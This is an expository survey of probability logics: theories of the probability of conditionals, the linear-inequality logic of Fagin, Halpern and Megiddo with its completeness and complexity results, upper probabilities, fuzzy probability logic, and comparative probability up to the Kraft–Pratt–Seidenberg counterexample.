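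The following disagreement also suggests that conditionals are not simply true or false. Alice, Bea and Carla each secretly draw one marble from an urn that held only a red, a blue and a yellow one. An observer says, "If Carla did not draw yellow, she drew blue." Alice, who has the red marble, can accept this. Bea, who has the blue one, can reject it. Neither has any false belief about the marbles, but one of them would be wrong if the conditional were simply true or false.

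To evaluate A ⇒ C on this account, an agent drops the worlds where A is false, rescales the remaining weights, and finds the probability of C. For the nested sentence, the agent does this twice, which leaves only the outcome two and gives probability 1. The account therefore satisfies the *import-export* principle, that A ⇒ (B ⇒ C) and (A ∧ B) ⇒ C have the same probability.

The drawback is that "and", "or" and "not" need a new explanation when they apply to conditionals, as Lewis complained in 1976. Ciardelli and Ommundsen reply that "and" also joins questions, which do not express propositions either. But they acknowledge that the probability of conjunctions like the one above is an open problem for theories of their kind.

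### Probabilities over sequences of worlds

In 1976 van Fraassen kept conditionals as ordinary sentences but evaluated them at infinite sequences of worlds rather than single worlds, with each world drawn independently according to the agent's probabilities. A factual sentence is true of a sequence if it is true at the first world. A ⇒ C is true of a sequence if C is true of the part that starts at the first world where A is true.

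For factual A and C, the probability that A is false n times and then true together with C is (1 − P(A))ⁿ × P(A ∧ C). Summing over n = 0, 1, 2, … gives P(A ∧ C)/P(A), the conditional probability of C given A. In Hájek's example the sum is 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2, which is the probability of a set of sequences but not of any set of the three worlds.

The connectives work classically here, so line 1 of Lewis's proof is correct, but line 3 fails. Let A be "even" and C be "six", and suppose the agent learns that the outcome was not six. This information concerns only the first world in the sequence. If that world is a two or a four, "if even, six" is false. If it is odd, which has probability 3/5, the conditional's truth depends on later draws, and it is true with probability 1/3. Its probability given "not six" is therefore 1/5, not 0, and line 1 gives 1/6 + 1/5 × 5/6 = 1/3, which is the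 probability of "six" given "even".

The agent's new probability function no longer satisfies the hypothesis, since P(six given even) is now 0, so the class is not closed under conditionalizing. Van Fraassen (2024) argues in *Probabilities of Conditionals* that this was to be expected. If a class is closed, an inference from φ to ψ that preserves certainty cannot lower probability. Otherwise φ ∧ ¬ψ would have positive probability for some function in the class, and learning it would make φ certain and ψ certainly false. But the step from "not even, or six" to "if even, six" preserves certainty and lowers the probability from 2/3 to 1/3.

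Lewis assumed a fixed meaning for ⇒ because he thought people could not otherwise disagree about a conditional. Van Fraassen replies that a conditional may express the speaker's own opinions, and that two speakers can disagree by expressing different ones. Ciardelli and Ommundsen object that we can assess what someone else has already said. If we overhear Alice say "if it was low, it was a two", the probability that she is right is 1/3, but it is 1 given that the outcome was even, and supposing that the outcome was even cannot change what she said.

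Import-export also fails for the sequences. Given "even", the first world is a two with probability 1/3. Otherwise it is a four or a six, and later draws make "if low, two" true with probability 1/3, so the nested sentence has probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. The hypothesis also fails for some antecedents that contain conditionals.

In 1994 Stalnaker and Richard Jeffrey replaced the sequences with averages over them. Among sequences that start at a world where A is false, A ⇒ C is true with probability P(C given A), so they treated the conditional as a quantity that takes this value at every world where A is false.

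### McGee and modus ponens

Vann McGee's 1989 theory keeps import-export, so it gives the nested sentence probability 1. Under its rule for conjunctions, P(D ∧ (A ⇒ C)) = P(D) × P(A ⇒ C) if D and A exclude each other. In the test conjunction, the case "it was a two, and if it was odd, it was a one" has probability 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18. The case where it was a one has the same probability, so the total is 1/9.

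McGee gives up modus ponens when the consequent is itself a conditional. In his example, the Republican Ronald Reagan is the favourite in the 1980 US presidential election, the Democrat Jimmy Carter is second, and another Republican, John Anderson, is far behind. Suppose their probabilities of winning are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Then:

- "If a Republican wins, then if Reagan does not win, Anderson will" has probability 1.
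- "A Republican will win" has probability 0.75.
- "If Reagan does not win, Anderson will" has probability 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17.

The conclusion's uncertainty, 0.83, exceeds the premises' total uncertainty of 0.25, so the argument is not p-valid. Modus ponens is still p-valid when the consequent is factual.

### A third truth value

*Trivalent Conditionals* (Égré, Rossi and Sprenger, 2023) keeps truth conditions but adds a third value, "indeterminate". It uses truth tables that William Cooper published in 1968. A ⇒ C is indeterminate if A is false and otherwise has the value of C. A conjunction is false if either part is false, indeterminate if both parts are indeterminate, and otherwise true. The probability of a sentence is the weight of the worlds where it is true, divided by the weight of the worlds where it is true or false.

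The test conjunction is true if the outcome was one or two and false otherwise, so it has probability 1/3. For a simple conditional the definition gives the conditional probability. Every compound is equivalent to a simple conditional or a factual sentence. If A, B, C and D are factual:

- ¬(A ⇒ C) is equivalent to A ⇒ ¬C.
- A ⇒ (B ⇒ C) is equivalent to (A ∧ B) ⇒ C.
- (A ⇒ B) ⇒ C is equivalent to (A → B) ⇒ C.
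- (A ⇒ B) ∧ (C ⇒ D) is equivalent to Adams's quasi-conjunction of its two parts.

Stalnaker's hypothesis then holds for all sentences, but partly by definition, because Égré and colleagues define the probability of C given A as P(A ⇒ C) instead of as a ratio. On this definition, lines 2 and 3 of Lewis's proof are correct, but line 1 is false, since it gives "if even, six" a probability of 1/6 instead of 1/3.

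The reduction to simple conditionals also yields completeness results. In *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals*, Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2024) distinguish a logic C, which preserves certainty, from a logic U, in which the conclusion of a valid argument is always at least as probable as the conjunction of some of the premises. An argument is valid in C exactly when its conclusion is false only where at least one premise is false. Cooper used the same definition and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gave a complete set of rules for it. An argument with finitely many premises is valid in U exactly when its translation into simple conditionals is p-valid, so system P is complete for U after translation. Modus ponens is valid in C, but in U it fails for nested conditionals, as it does for McGee.

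Schulz's *A Note on Two Theorems by Adams and McGee* (*Review of Symbolic Logic*, 2009) argues that no plausible three-valued account of compounds agrees with p-validity on simple conditionals. The result assumes that conjunction is classical, meaning that premises entail φ ∧ ψ exactly when they entail both φ and ψ. Égré and colleagues accept the result and give up classical conjunction. In U, φ ∧ ψ does not always entail ψ, because the conjunction is true when φ is true and ψ is indeterminate. They defend this choice with sentences like the test conjunction, which seems to have probability 1/3 although its parts make claims about different outcomes, and they cite experiments by Santorio and Wellwood that support this judgment.

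Other conjunctions are harder to defend. In a 2026 blog post, *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals*, Schwarz points out that conjoining a tautology with a conditional turns it into the material conditional. "If it was low, it was a two" has probability 1/3, but "it was low or not low, and if it was low, it was a two" has probability 2/3, because the conjunction is true at every high outcome. The experiments do not help defend this result, since adding a tautology should make no difference.

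Schwarz thinks that a proposal Lewis drafted in 1969 but never published might avoid the problem. On that proposal, a conditional has the truth conditions of A → C but presupposes A, and its probability is calculated assuming that the presupposition is true. Incompatible presuppositions, such as "even" and "odd", could then cancel out in a conjunction, while a conditional joined to a tautology would keep its presupposition. Neither Lewis nor Schwarz gives general rules for this.

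### Coherent betting prices

Gilio, Over and colleagues (2023), in *On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems*, start from de Finetti's conditional bets. An agent pays a price x for a bet on A ⇒ C that returns 1 if won, 0 if lost, and x if called off because A is false. They take these three amounts as the values of the conditional. The average value is P(A ∧ C) + x × (1 − P(A)), which equals x exactly when x is the conditional probability P(C | A). Prices are coherent if no finite combination of bets guarantees a loss whenever at least one of the bets is not called off.

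A conjunction of two conditionals is worth 1 if both bets win and 0 if either loses. If one wins and the other is called off, the conjunction is worth the price of the bet that was called off. In the test conjunction, rolling a one or a two wins one bet and calls off the other, which has a price of 1/3. The price of the conjunction is therefore 2/6 × 1/3 = 1/9. As in ordinary probability theory, a conjunction is never worth more than either part.

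Import-export fails on this account, and Gilio and colleagues think it should. If it held, (A ∨ B) ⇒ (¬A ⇒ B) would always have probability 1, because A ∨ B and ¬A together entail B. But the step from A ∨ B to ¬A ⇒ B is not p-valid. McGee, as well as Égré and colleagues, can accept both that the nested conditional always has probability 1 and that the step is not p-valid only because they give up modus ponens for nested conditionals.

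With betting prices, modus ponens remains p-valid in McGee's election example, but only because the nested premise gets a low price. If Anderson wins, "if Reagan does not win, Anderson will" is worth 1. If Reagan wins, that conditional is worth its price, 1/6. The nested premise is therefore worth (0.05 + 0.70 × 1/6)/0.75, or about 0.22. Yet anyone who knows that Reagan and Anderson are the only Republicans running would be certain of it.

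## The logic of linear inequalities of Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo

Statements about probabilities avoid the problems of compound conditionals because each is either true or false of a given agent. Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo built a logic on such statements in *A logic for reasoning about probabilities* (1988; full version 1990). Their logic is the main example of a logic with probability in the language.

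### The language and its models

The language has two layers. The lower layer is propositional logic. The upper layer has basic formulas of the form

a₁w(φ₁) + … + aₖw(φₖ) ≥ c,

where φ₁, …, φₖ are sentences of the lower layer and a₁, …, aₖ and c are integers. The ordinary connectives then combine these formulas. Integers are enough to express fractions, since 10w(R) ≥ 7 means that w(R) is at least 0.7. For any sum t, the formula t ≤ c is short for −t ≥ −c, and the connectives define < and = as before.

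The basic formula above is true in a model with probability measure μ if a₁μ(φ₁) + … + aₖμ(φₖ) ≥ c. For example, suppose Ann gives rain (R) probability 0.7 and cold (C) probability 0.5. The formula w(R) − 2w(C) ≥ 0, which means "rain is at least twice as probable as cold", is false in her model because 0.7 − 2(0.5) = −0.3.

The formula 2w(R ∧ C) − w(R) ≥ 0 is true in Ann's model, and means that the probability of cold given rain is at least 1/2. Ivanovska and Giese define all bounds on single conditional probabilities in this way in *Probabilistic Logic with Conditional Independence Formulae*. The language does not contain Adams's conditional R ⇒ C, but the formula w(R ∧ C) − r·w(R) ≥ 0 expresses the claim that this conditional has a value of at least r. This formula can be negated or combined with others. If w(R) = 0, it is true, which agrees with Adams's stipulation that the conditional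 then has a value of 1.

Upper-layer formulas cannot occur inside w or combine directly with lower-layer sentences, so neither w(w(R) ≥ 1/2) ≥ 1/2 nor R ∧ w(R) ≥ 1/2 is in the language. Each formula is therefore true or false of a whole model rather than at particular worlds.

### The axioms

The proof system has three parts:

- **Propositional reasoning.** Every formula with the form of a tautology is an axiom, and modus ponens is a rule.
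- **Linear inequalities.** Every formula that comes from a valid statement about linear inequalities is an axiom. For example, (x ≥ y ∧ y ≥ z) → x ≥ z holds for all real numbers, so replacing x, y and z with any three terms w(φ), w(ψ) and w(χ) gives an axiom.
- **Probability.** There are four principles:
  - w(φ) ≥ 0
  - w(true) = 1
  - w(φ ∧ ψ) + w(φ ∧ ¬ψ) = w(φ) (additivity)
  - w(φ) = w(ψ), if φ and ψ are logically equivalent

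The system is sound. For instance, additivity is valid because exactly one of φ ∧ ψ and φ ∧ ¬ψ is true in each world where φ is true. Additivity also directly implies the principle that cannot be proved from Aumann's axioms, since w(R) = w(R ∧ C) + w(R ∧ ¬C).

The familiar rule for negation takes four steps:

1. w(true ∧ φ) + w(true ∧ ¬φ) = w(true) (additivity)
2. w(true ∧ φ) = w(φ) and w(true ∧ ¬φ) = w(¬φ) (equivalent sentences)
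3. w(true) = 1 (axiom)
4. w(¬φ) = 1 − w(φ) (from 1 to 3, by linear inequalities)

When φ is "true", this gives w(false) = 0.

The axioms about linear inequalities include every valid one, so there are infinitely many, but a short list of patterns can replace them. Baldi, Cintula and Noguera (2020), in *Classical and Fuzzy Two-Layered Modal Logics for Uncertainty*, present the seven that Fagin and colleagues used. One is w(φ) ≥ w(φ). The others let us add a term with coefficient 0, reorder terms, add two inequalities, multiply an inequality by a positive integer, lower a bound, and assert that t ≥ c or t ≤ c.

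### The completeness proof

To prove weak completeness, we show that if a formula f has no model, then ¬f is provable. Every valid formula g is then provable, because ¬g has no model. The proof handles one formula at a time, so it avoids the infinite sets of bounds for which the canonical model construction fails.

**Step 1: reduce f to conjunctions.** By propositional logic, f is provably equivalent to a disjunction g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₘ, where each gᵢ is a conjunction of basic formulas and negated basic formulas. If f has no model, none of the gᵢ has one. If we can prove every ¬gᵢ, then propositional logic yields ¬f. So let g be one of these conjunctions.

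The second step rewrites g in terms of atoms. Suppose g contains N basic sentences p₁, …, p_N. Additivity splits each w(φ) in g into w(φ ∧ p₁) + w(φ ∧ ¬p₁), then splits each of these terms by p₂, and so on. After N rounds, w(φ) is a sum of terms w(φ ∧ δ), one for each of the 2ᴺ atoms δ. If δ entails φ, then φ ∧ δ is equivalent to δ. Otherwise it is a contradiction and has weight 0. The system therefore proves that w(φ) equals the sum of w(δ) over the atoms δ that entail φ.

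The third step turns g into a system of linear inequalities by replacing the weights of the atoms with unknowns x₁, x₂ and so on. Each part of g becomes an inequality, and a negated part becomes a strict one, because ¬(t ≥ c) means −t > −c. We add xⱼ ≥ 0 for every j and x₁ + x₂ + … = 1, which follow from the axioms. Any solution gives weights to the atoms, and the atoms with these weights are a model of g. Since g has no model, the system has no solution.

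**Step 4: refute the system by adding up its lines.** If a finite system of linear inequalities has no solution, we can multiply some of its lines by positive numbers and add them up to get a false line without unknowns, such as 0 ≥ 1 or 0 > 0. This is a form of Farkas's lemma, and we can prove it by eliminating the unknowns one by one. Each line that mentions x₁ gives a lower or an upper bound on x₁ in terms of the other unknowns. A suitable value for x₁ exists exactly when every lower bound is compatible with every upper bound. To compare a lower bound with an upper bound, we add positive multiples of their two lines so that x₁ cancels out. Doing this for every unknown leaves lines that contain only numbers. If all of them were true, we could work backwards to a solution, so one of them is false, and it is a sum of positive multiples of the original lines.

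Since the coefficients are integers, the multipliers can be integers too. The axioms allow inequalities to be multiplied by these integers and added, so the system derives the false line from g and therefore proves ¬g.

### A worked case

Suppose an agent gives p probability at least 2/3, gives p → q probability at least 2/3, and gives q probability less than 1/3. Let x₁ be the weight of p ∧ q, x₂ of p ∧ ¬q, x₃ of ¬p ∧ q, and x₄ of ¬p ∧ ¬q. The refutation uses five lines:

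- (a) x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2/3, from w(p) ≥ 2/3
- (b) x₁ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 2/3, from w(p → q) ≥ 2/3
- (c) −x₁ − x₃ > −1/3, from w(q) < 1/3
- (d) −x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − x₄ ≥ −1, because the weights add up to 1
- (e) x₃ ≥ 0

Adding (a) to (d) gives −x₃ > 0, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 − 1 = 0. Adding (e) gives 0 > 0. The three opinions are therefore inconsistent, and the system proves

[w(p) ≥ 2/3 ∧ w(p → q) ≥ 2/3] → w(q) ≥ 1/3.

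Nilsson's method gives the same lower bound, 2/3 + 2/3 − 1, and shows that no higher one holds.

Adding up lines can also be understood as combining bets. Gillett, Scherl and Shafer (2006), in *A Probabilistic Logic Based on the Acceptability of Gambles*, treat a linear inequality as the claim that an agent finds a certain gamble acceptable, which in the usual models means that its expected payoff is not negative. Our agent is willing to pay 2/3 each for a ticket worth 1 if p is true and a ticket worth 1 if p → q is true. The agent would also be glad to sell a ticket worth 1 if q is true for 1/3. Together, the three deals lose the agent 1 if ¬p ∧ q is true and break even otherwise, yet the agent expects a profit from them.

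The logic of Gillett and colleagues has rules for scaling and combining gambles but no connectives between its sentences, so it covers only a small part of what Fagin and colleagues' logic can express. But it allows an agent to find neither a gamble nor its opposite acceptable. Fagin and colleagues' models rule this out, because in each model at least one of the two gambles has a non-negative expected payoff.

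### Small models and NP-completeness

The proof uses 2ᴺ atoms for a formula with N basic sentences, so 50 basic sentences give more than a quadrillion unknowns. Every satisfiable formula still has a model with few worlds.

Suppose f contains r different terms w(φ₁), …, w(φᵣ). In any finite model of f, the weights of the worlds satisfy r + 1 equations, one for the probability of each φᵢ and one for the total of 1. If more than r + 1 worlds have positive weight, there are more unknowns than equations, so we can shift weight among these worlds without changing any of the r + 1 totals. We continue the shift until some world's weight reaches 0, and repeat until at most r + 1 worlds have positive weight. The probabilities of φ₁, …, φᵣ are unchanged, so f is still true.

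For example, suppose f mentions only w(R) and w(C). Ann's weights are 0.4 for rain and cold, 0.3 for rain only, 0.1 for cold only and 0.2 for neither. Taking 0.1 each from "rain only" and "cold only" and adding 0.1 each to "both" and "neither" changes the weights to 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0.3. Rain still has probability 0.7 and cold 0.5, but only three worlds now have positive weight.

The weights can also be simple fractions. *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation* restates the theorem to say that a satisfiable system of inequalities has a solution with at most as many non-zero entries as there are symbols in the formula, and that the number of digits in each entry is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the formula.

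These facts show how hard it is to decide whether a formula has a model. The problem is in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem. Here, a proposed solution is a short list of worlds with their weights, and the computer checks it by working out which φᵢ are true at each world, adding up the weights and testing the inequalities. The problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, for the same reason as Nilsson's, so satisfiability is NP-complete, as it is for propositional logic. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals with Summation Operators* (2024), satisfiability is already NP-complete for the simpler language without sums of probabilities, so adding the sums does not put the problem in a harder class.

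### Conditional probability and products

The linear language can state a numerical bound on one conditional probability, but it cannot in general compare two. "C is at least as probable given A as D is given B" amounts to

w(A ∧ C)·w(B) ≥ w(B ∧ D)·w(A),

which multiplies probabilities together. Independence, w(R ∧ C) = w(R)·w(C), does so too. No linear formula can express it. Among agents who give R and C the same probability x, independence requires the probability of R ∧ C to be x². The points (x, x²) form a curve, whereas a formula of the linear language can only pick out regions with straight edges. *Probing the Quantitative–Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) accordingly treats the distinction between additive and multiplicative systems as a basic way to classify languages for probability.

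Fagin and colleagues also considered a language with products, in which the basic formulas are polynomial inequalities. The first three steps of the completeness proof still work, but adding up inequalities is no longer enough. For example, w(p)·w(¬p) > 1/4 has no model, because if x is the value of w(p), the product is x(1 − x) = 1/4 − (x − 1/2)², and a square is never negative. A refutation has to use that fact about squares. They therefore relied on the theory of real closed fields, a set of axioms for addition, multiplication and order that proves every truth about the real numbers that can be stated in those terms. Baldi and colleagues note that a later axiomatization stays within the language of polynomial inequalities but needs an infinitary rule.

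Fagin and colleagues proved that satisfiability with products is NP-hard and in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. According to *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025), Mossé and colleagues have since proved that it is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to asking whether some real numbers satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities. ∃ℝ lies between NP and PSPACE, and nobody has shown that it differs from either.

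The difficulty comes more from the arithmetic than from the events. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2025) proves that the problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even when every variable has only two values and each probability term mentions only one variable. Summation signs make the problem harder still, because a sum over all combinations of values of 50 two-valued variables fits on one line but has 2⁵⁰ terms. *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality* (2023) shows that satisfiability for a language with such sums is at least as hard as every problem in nondeterministic exponential time, the counterpart of NP in which proposed solutions can be exponentially long.

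Ivanovska and Giese instead kept the inequalities linear and added separate formulas for conditional independence, aiming to describe Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that determine a probability distribution from conditional probabilities and independence assumptions. They proved that their rules derive every conditional probability that such a network determines for combinations of its variables. They do not claim completeness for the whole language.

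### Events without a definite probability

Halpern and Pucella describe a bag of 100 marbles, 30 of them red and the other 70 either blue or yellow in unknown proportions. If someone draws a marble at random, red has probability 0.3, and "blue or yellow" has 0.7, but nothing determines the probability of blue. We can keep the language of linear inequalities and change what w means:

| Meaning of w | Red | Blue | Yellow | Blue or yellow |
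|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, if half of the 70 are blue | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Inner measure | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Upper probability | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

**Inner measures.** When the measure μ assigns probabilities only to some sets of worlds, called measurable, the inner measure of an event is the highest probability of any measurable set inside it. The only measurable set inside "blue" is the empty set, so the inner measure of "blue" is 0. Additivity fails because the inner measures of "blue" and "yellow" add up to 0, while the inner measure of "blue or yellow" is 0.7.

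Fagin and colleagues showed that this interpretation corresponds exactly to replacing probability functions with the belief functions of Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, which measure how far the evidence supports a claim. Support for φ and for ¬φ can add up to less than 1. For two sentences, the inequality that replaces additivity is

w(φ ∨ ψ) ≥ w(φ) + w(ψ) − w(φ ∧ ψ),

and there is a similar inequality for every larger number of sentences. For probabilities, all of these are equations. The resulting system is complete, and satisfiability is again NP-complete.

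**Upper probabilities.** Halpern and Pucella represent the marbles by a set of probability measures, one for each possible proportion of blue. They let w(φ) be the upper probability of φ, which is the highest probability that any measure in the set assigns to φ, or the least upper bound if there is no highest. The lower probability of φ is 1 − w(¬φ), so the language can express both upper and lower probabilities.

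Their axioms are the same as those of Fagin and colleagues except that a covering axiom replaces additivity. Suppose that at least k of the sentences φ₁, …, φₘ are true at every world, and at least k + n of them are true at every world where φ is true. Then

w(φ₁) + … + w(φₘ) ≥ k + n·w(φ).

The axiom is valid because every measure μ in the set satisfies μ(φ₁) + … + μ(φₘ) ≥ k + n·μ(φ), which follows from averaging the number of true φᵢ over the worlds. Since each μ(φᵢ) is at most w(φᵢ), the left side of the axiom is at least k + n·μ(φ) for every μ, and hence at least k + n·w(φ).

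At least one of "blue" and "not blue" is true at every world, so their upper probabilities add up to at least 1. In the marble example they add up to 0.7 + 1 = 1.7. When φ is φ₁ ∨ φ₂, the axiom with k = 0 and n = 1 gives w(φ₁ ∨ φ₂) ≤ w(φ₁) + w(φ₂).

Simpler axioms do not suffice. An obvious candidate is that if two events exclude each other, the upper probability of their union is at most the sum of their upper probabilities, and at least the upper probability of one plus the lower probability of the other. Halpern and Pucella tested this on four worlds a, b, c and d with four measures:

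| Measure | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ₁ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| μ₂ | 0 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| μ₃ | 1/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| μ₄ | 3/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

The upper probability of {a, b, c} is 3/4. If we raise only this value to 0.8, the candidate axiom still holds, but no set of measures has these upper probabilities. The covering axiom rules out 0.8. The sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c} cover {a, b, c} twice, and each has upper probability 1/2, so the upper probability of {a, b, c} is at most 3/2 ÷ 2 = 3/4.

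The completeness proof needs two changes. First, upper probabilities of atoms do not determine those of other sentences, so there must be one unknown for each sentence, up to equivalence. With two basic sentences, that makes 16 unknowns instead of 4. Second, the covering axiom has infinitely many instances even for finitely many sentences, because the same φᵢ can occur any number of times in the list. Halpern and Pucella proved that for each finite number of worlds, finitely many instances imply all the rest, but their proof gives no estimate of how many.

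Satisfiability is also NP-complete for the logic of upper probabilities. If a formula with s symbols has a model, it has one with at most s² worlds and s measures. Since the same complexity holds for probabilities, inner measures, belief functions and upper probabilities, Halpern and Pucella conjectured that a single theorem underlies all four results.

### Degrees of truth for "probably"

Hájek, Godo and Esteva (1995), in *Fuzzy Logic and Probability*, proposed a different way to put probability into the language. The statement "it will probably rain" is vague, like "the pressure is high", and its degree of truth can be the probability of rain. They agreed that this probability is not the degree of truth of "it will rain". If Pr(φ) stands for "probably φ", then in Ann's case Pr(R) is true to degree 0.7.

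The sentences inside Pr still follow classical logic, while Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1, governs the connectives outside it. If two formulas have the values x and y, then

- "not" gives 1 − x
- "if … then" gives 1 − x + y, or 1 if that is smaller
- the sum ⊕ gives x + y, or 1 if that is smaller
- the strong conjunction ⊗ gives x + y − 1, or 0 if that is larger.

These connectives are truth-functional, but they apply to statements about probability, not to events. For Ann, Pr(R) ⊗ Pr(C) has the value 0.7 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.2, while Pr(R ∧ C) has the value 0.4.

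As Baldi and colleagues set them out, the axioms for Pr are much shorter than those for linear inequalities. One of them is

[Pr(φ) ⊗ Pr(φ → ψ)] → Pr(ψ).

This axiom is fully true exactly when w(ψ) ≥ w(φ) + w(φ → ψ) − 1, so it covers the worked case above for every pair of values. Another axiom makes Pr(¬φ) equivalent to the negation of Pr(φ), and a third gives the probability of a disjunction. A rule lets us infer Pr(φ) whenever φ is a theorem.

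To prove completeness, one treats each Pr(φ) as a basic sentence of Łukasiewicz logic and adds the probability axioms as premises. This works for arguments with finitely many premises. *Encoding de Finetti's coherence within Lukasiewicz logic and MV-algebras* (2023) explains that it fails for infinite sets of premises because Łukasiewicz logic with real-number values is not complete for such sets.

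Baldi and colleagues proved that the two approaches can be translated into each other if the fuzzy language has an operator △, which turns the value 1 into 1 and every other value into 0. The inequality w(R) ≥ w(C) becomes △(Pr(C) → Pr(R)), since the conditional has the value 1 exactly when Pr(R) is at least Pr(C). Other linear inequalities can be translated because, as Robert McNaughton proved, every linear expression with integer coefficients has a Łukasiewicz formula that gives its value truncated to [0, 1]. In the other direction, the claim that a fuzzy formula has the value 1 becomes a combination of linear inequalities. For example, Pr(R) ⊕ Pr(C) has the value 1 exactly when w(R) + w(C) ≥ 1. Both translations preserve entailment. For polynomial inequalities, the fuzzy logic also needs a connective that multiplies values.

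Since the translations preserve entailment, the fuzzy language puts no new constraints on a coherent agent. Its advantage is that formulas can take intermediate truth values. For Ann, Pr(R) → Pr(C) has the value 1 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.8, which one can read as the degree to which rain is *not much* more probable than cold. The corresponding inequality w(C) ≥ w(R) is simply false.

Its complexity is also the same. Flaminio, Inoue and Kozhemiachenko (2026), in *Probabilistic Abduction in a Fuzzy Logic Framework*, state that satisfiability is NP-complete for the version with △ and numerical bounds. They use this version to look for probabilities that would explain an observed frequency, such as a town's weather being both cold and rainy at least 20% of the time. The background information in this example includes that sunny, warm days are half as common as rainy or cold ones. They express this by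 making Pr(sunny ∧ warm) ⊕ Pr(sunny ∧ warm) equivalent to Pr(rainy ∨ cold), and limit the probability of a sunny, warm day to at most 1/2 so that the sum is not cut off at 1.

The problem gets harder when the language can also describe how probabilities vary between situations. *Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics* (Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, 2025) adds an operator □ₐ, which gives a formula its lowest value across the situations that action a might lead to, or that agent a considers possible. If a is an agent, □ₐPr(φ) is therefore a lower probability, as in Halpern and Pucella's logic.

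In one of their examples, a robot fetches the right item from a warehouse with probability 0.8 if the light is on and 0.2 if it is off. Let a be the action of flipping the switch. The formula Pr(success) → □ₐPr(success), or "flipping the switch does not lower the chance of success much", has the value 1 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.4 when the light is on and 1 when it is off.

They proved that deciding whether finitely many premises entail a conclusion in this logic is PSPACE-complete if only finitely many situations are possible for each action or agent. Without products, the result also holds for infinitely many situations. The complexity with both products and infinitely many situations is still open. The new operators alone make the problem PSPACE-hard, since the modal logic K, which has no probabilities, is already PSPACE-complete.

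## Logics that only compare probabilities

People often compare how likely things are without measuring them. A voter may think her second-choice candidate is more likely to win than her first choice, and vote accordingly, without giving either a probability. *The Logic of Qualitative Probability* (Delgrande, Renne and Sack, 2019) uses this example to motivate a logic of comparisons. The basic formulas of such a logic have the form φ ≽ ψ, "φ is at least as likely as ψ". Formulas don't mention numbers, but each model still has a probability measure μ, and φ ≽ ψ is true exactly when μ(φ) ≥ μ(ψ). The formula φ ≻ ψ, "φ is more likely than ψ", is short for (φ ≽ ψ) ∧ ¬(ψ ≽ φ), and φ ≈ ψ, "φ and ψ are equally likely", is short for (φ ≽ ψ) ∧ (ψ ≽ φ).

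Philosophers of language such as Seth Yalcin also treat "probably" as a comparison, taking "probably φ" to mean that φ is more likely than not, written φ ≻ ¬φ. On this reading, two statements can each be probable without their conjunction being probable. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) generalises this by letting an agent believe whatever has a probability above some fixed threshold of at least 1/2.

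Patrick Suppes argued that people can compare probabilities directly but cannot directly judge their numerical values. *Probing the Quantitative–Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* adds that comparative judgments seem more reliable and more stable over time than numerical estimates. But a theory that starts from comparisons must explain when they fit a probability function.

### De Finetti's conjecture

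Suppose that finitely many outcomes are possible, and that an event is a set of outcomes. In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti proposed conditions that an agent's comparisons of events should meet:

1. Every event is at least as likely as the impossible event, and the certain event is more likely than the impossible one.
2. *Comparability:* for any events A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
3. *Transitivity:* if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
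4. *Quasi-additivity:* if C excludes both A and B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ C ≽ B ∪ C.

For example, an agent who thinks a marble is at least as likely to be red as blue must think "red or yellow" at least as likely as "blue or yellow".

An ordering agrees with a probability function P if A ≽ B exactly when P(A) ≥ P(B). Every ordering that agrees with a probability function meets the four conditions. De Finetti conjectured the converse in 1949, in reply to George Pólya, who thought numbers should play little part in models of belief. Snow recounts in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement* (2005) that de Finetti already knew how to guarantee an agreeing function by adding many equally likely events, such as the results of coin tosses. The conjecture was attractive because it needed no such additions.

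### The five-outcome counterexample

Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted the conjecture in 1959. Suppose there are five outcomes, numbered 1 to 5, and an agent makes the four comparisons in this table. The weights, used below, are out of 75.

| Less likely event | Weight | More likely event | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| {4} | 20 | {1, 3} | 17 |
| {2, 3} | 26 | {1, 4} | 27 |
| {1, 5} | 29 | {3, 4} | 30 |
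| {1, 3, 4} | 37 | {2, 5} | 38 |

If some probability function agreed with the comparisons and gave the outcomes probabilities p₁, …, p₅, the probabilities of the less likely events would add up to less than those of the more likely events. But both totals are 2p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ + p₅, because each outcome occurs equally often in the two columns.

These comparisons refute the conjecture only if they also belong to an ordering of all 32 events that meets de Finetti's conditions. Edelman, Gvozdeva and Slinko (2011), in *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders*, adapt a construction by Diane Maclagan that starts from a probability function and reverses one comparison. With the outcomes numbered as here, outcomes 1 to 5 have weights 7, 16, 10, 20 and 22. These weights give all 32 events different totals and produce the last three comparisons in the table, but not the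 first, because {4} weighs 20 and {1, 3} weighs 17.

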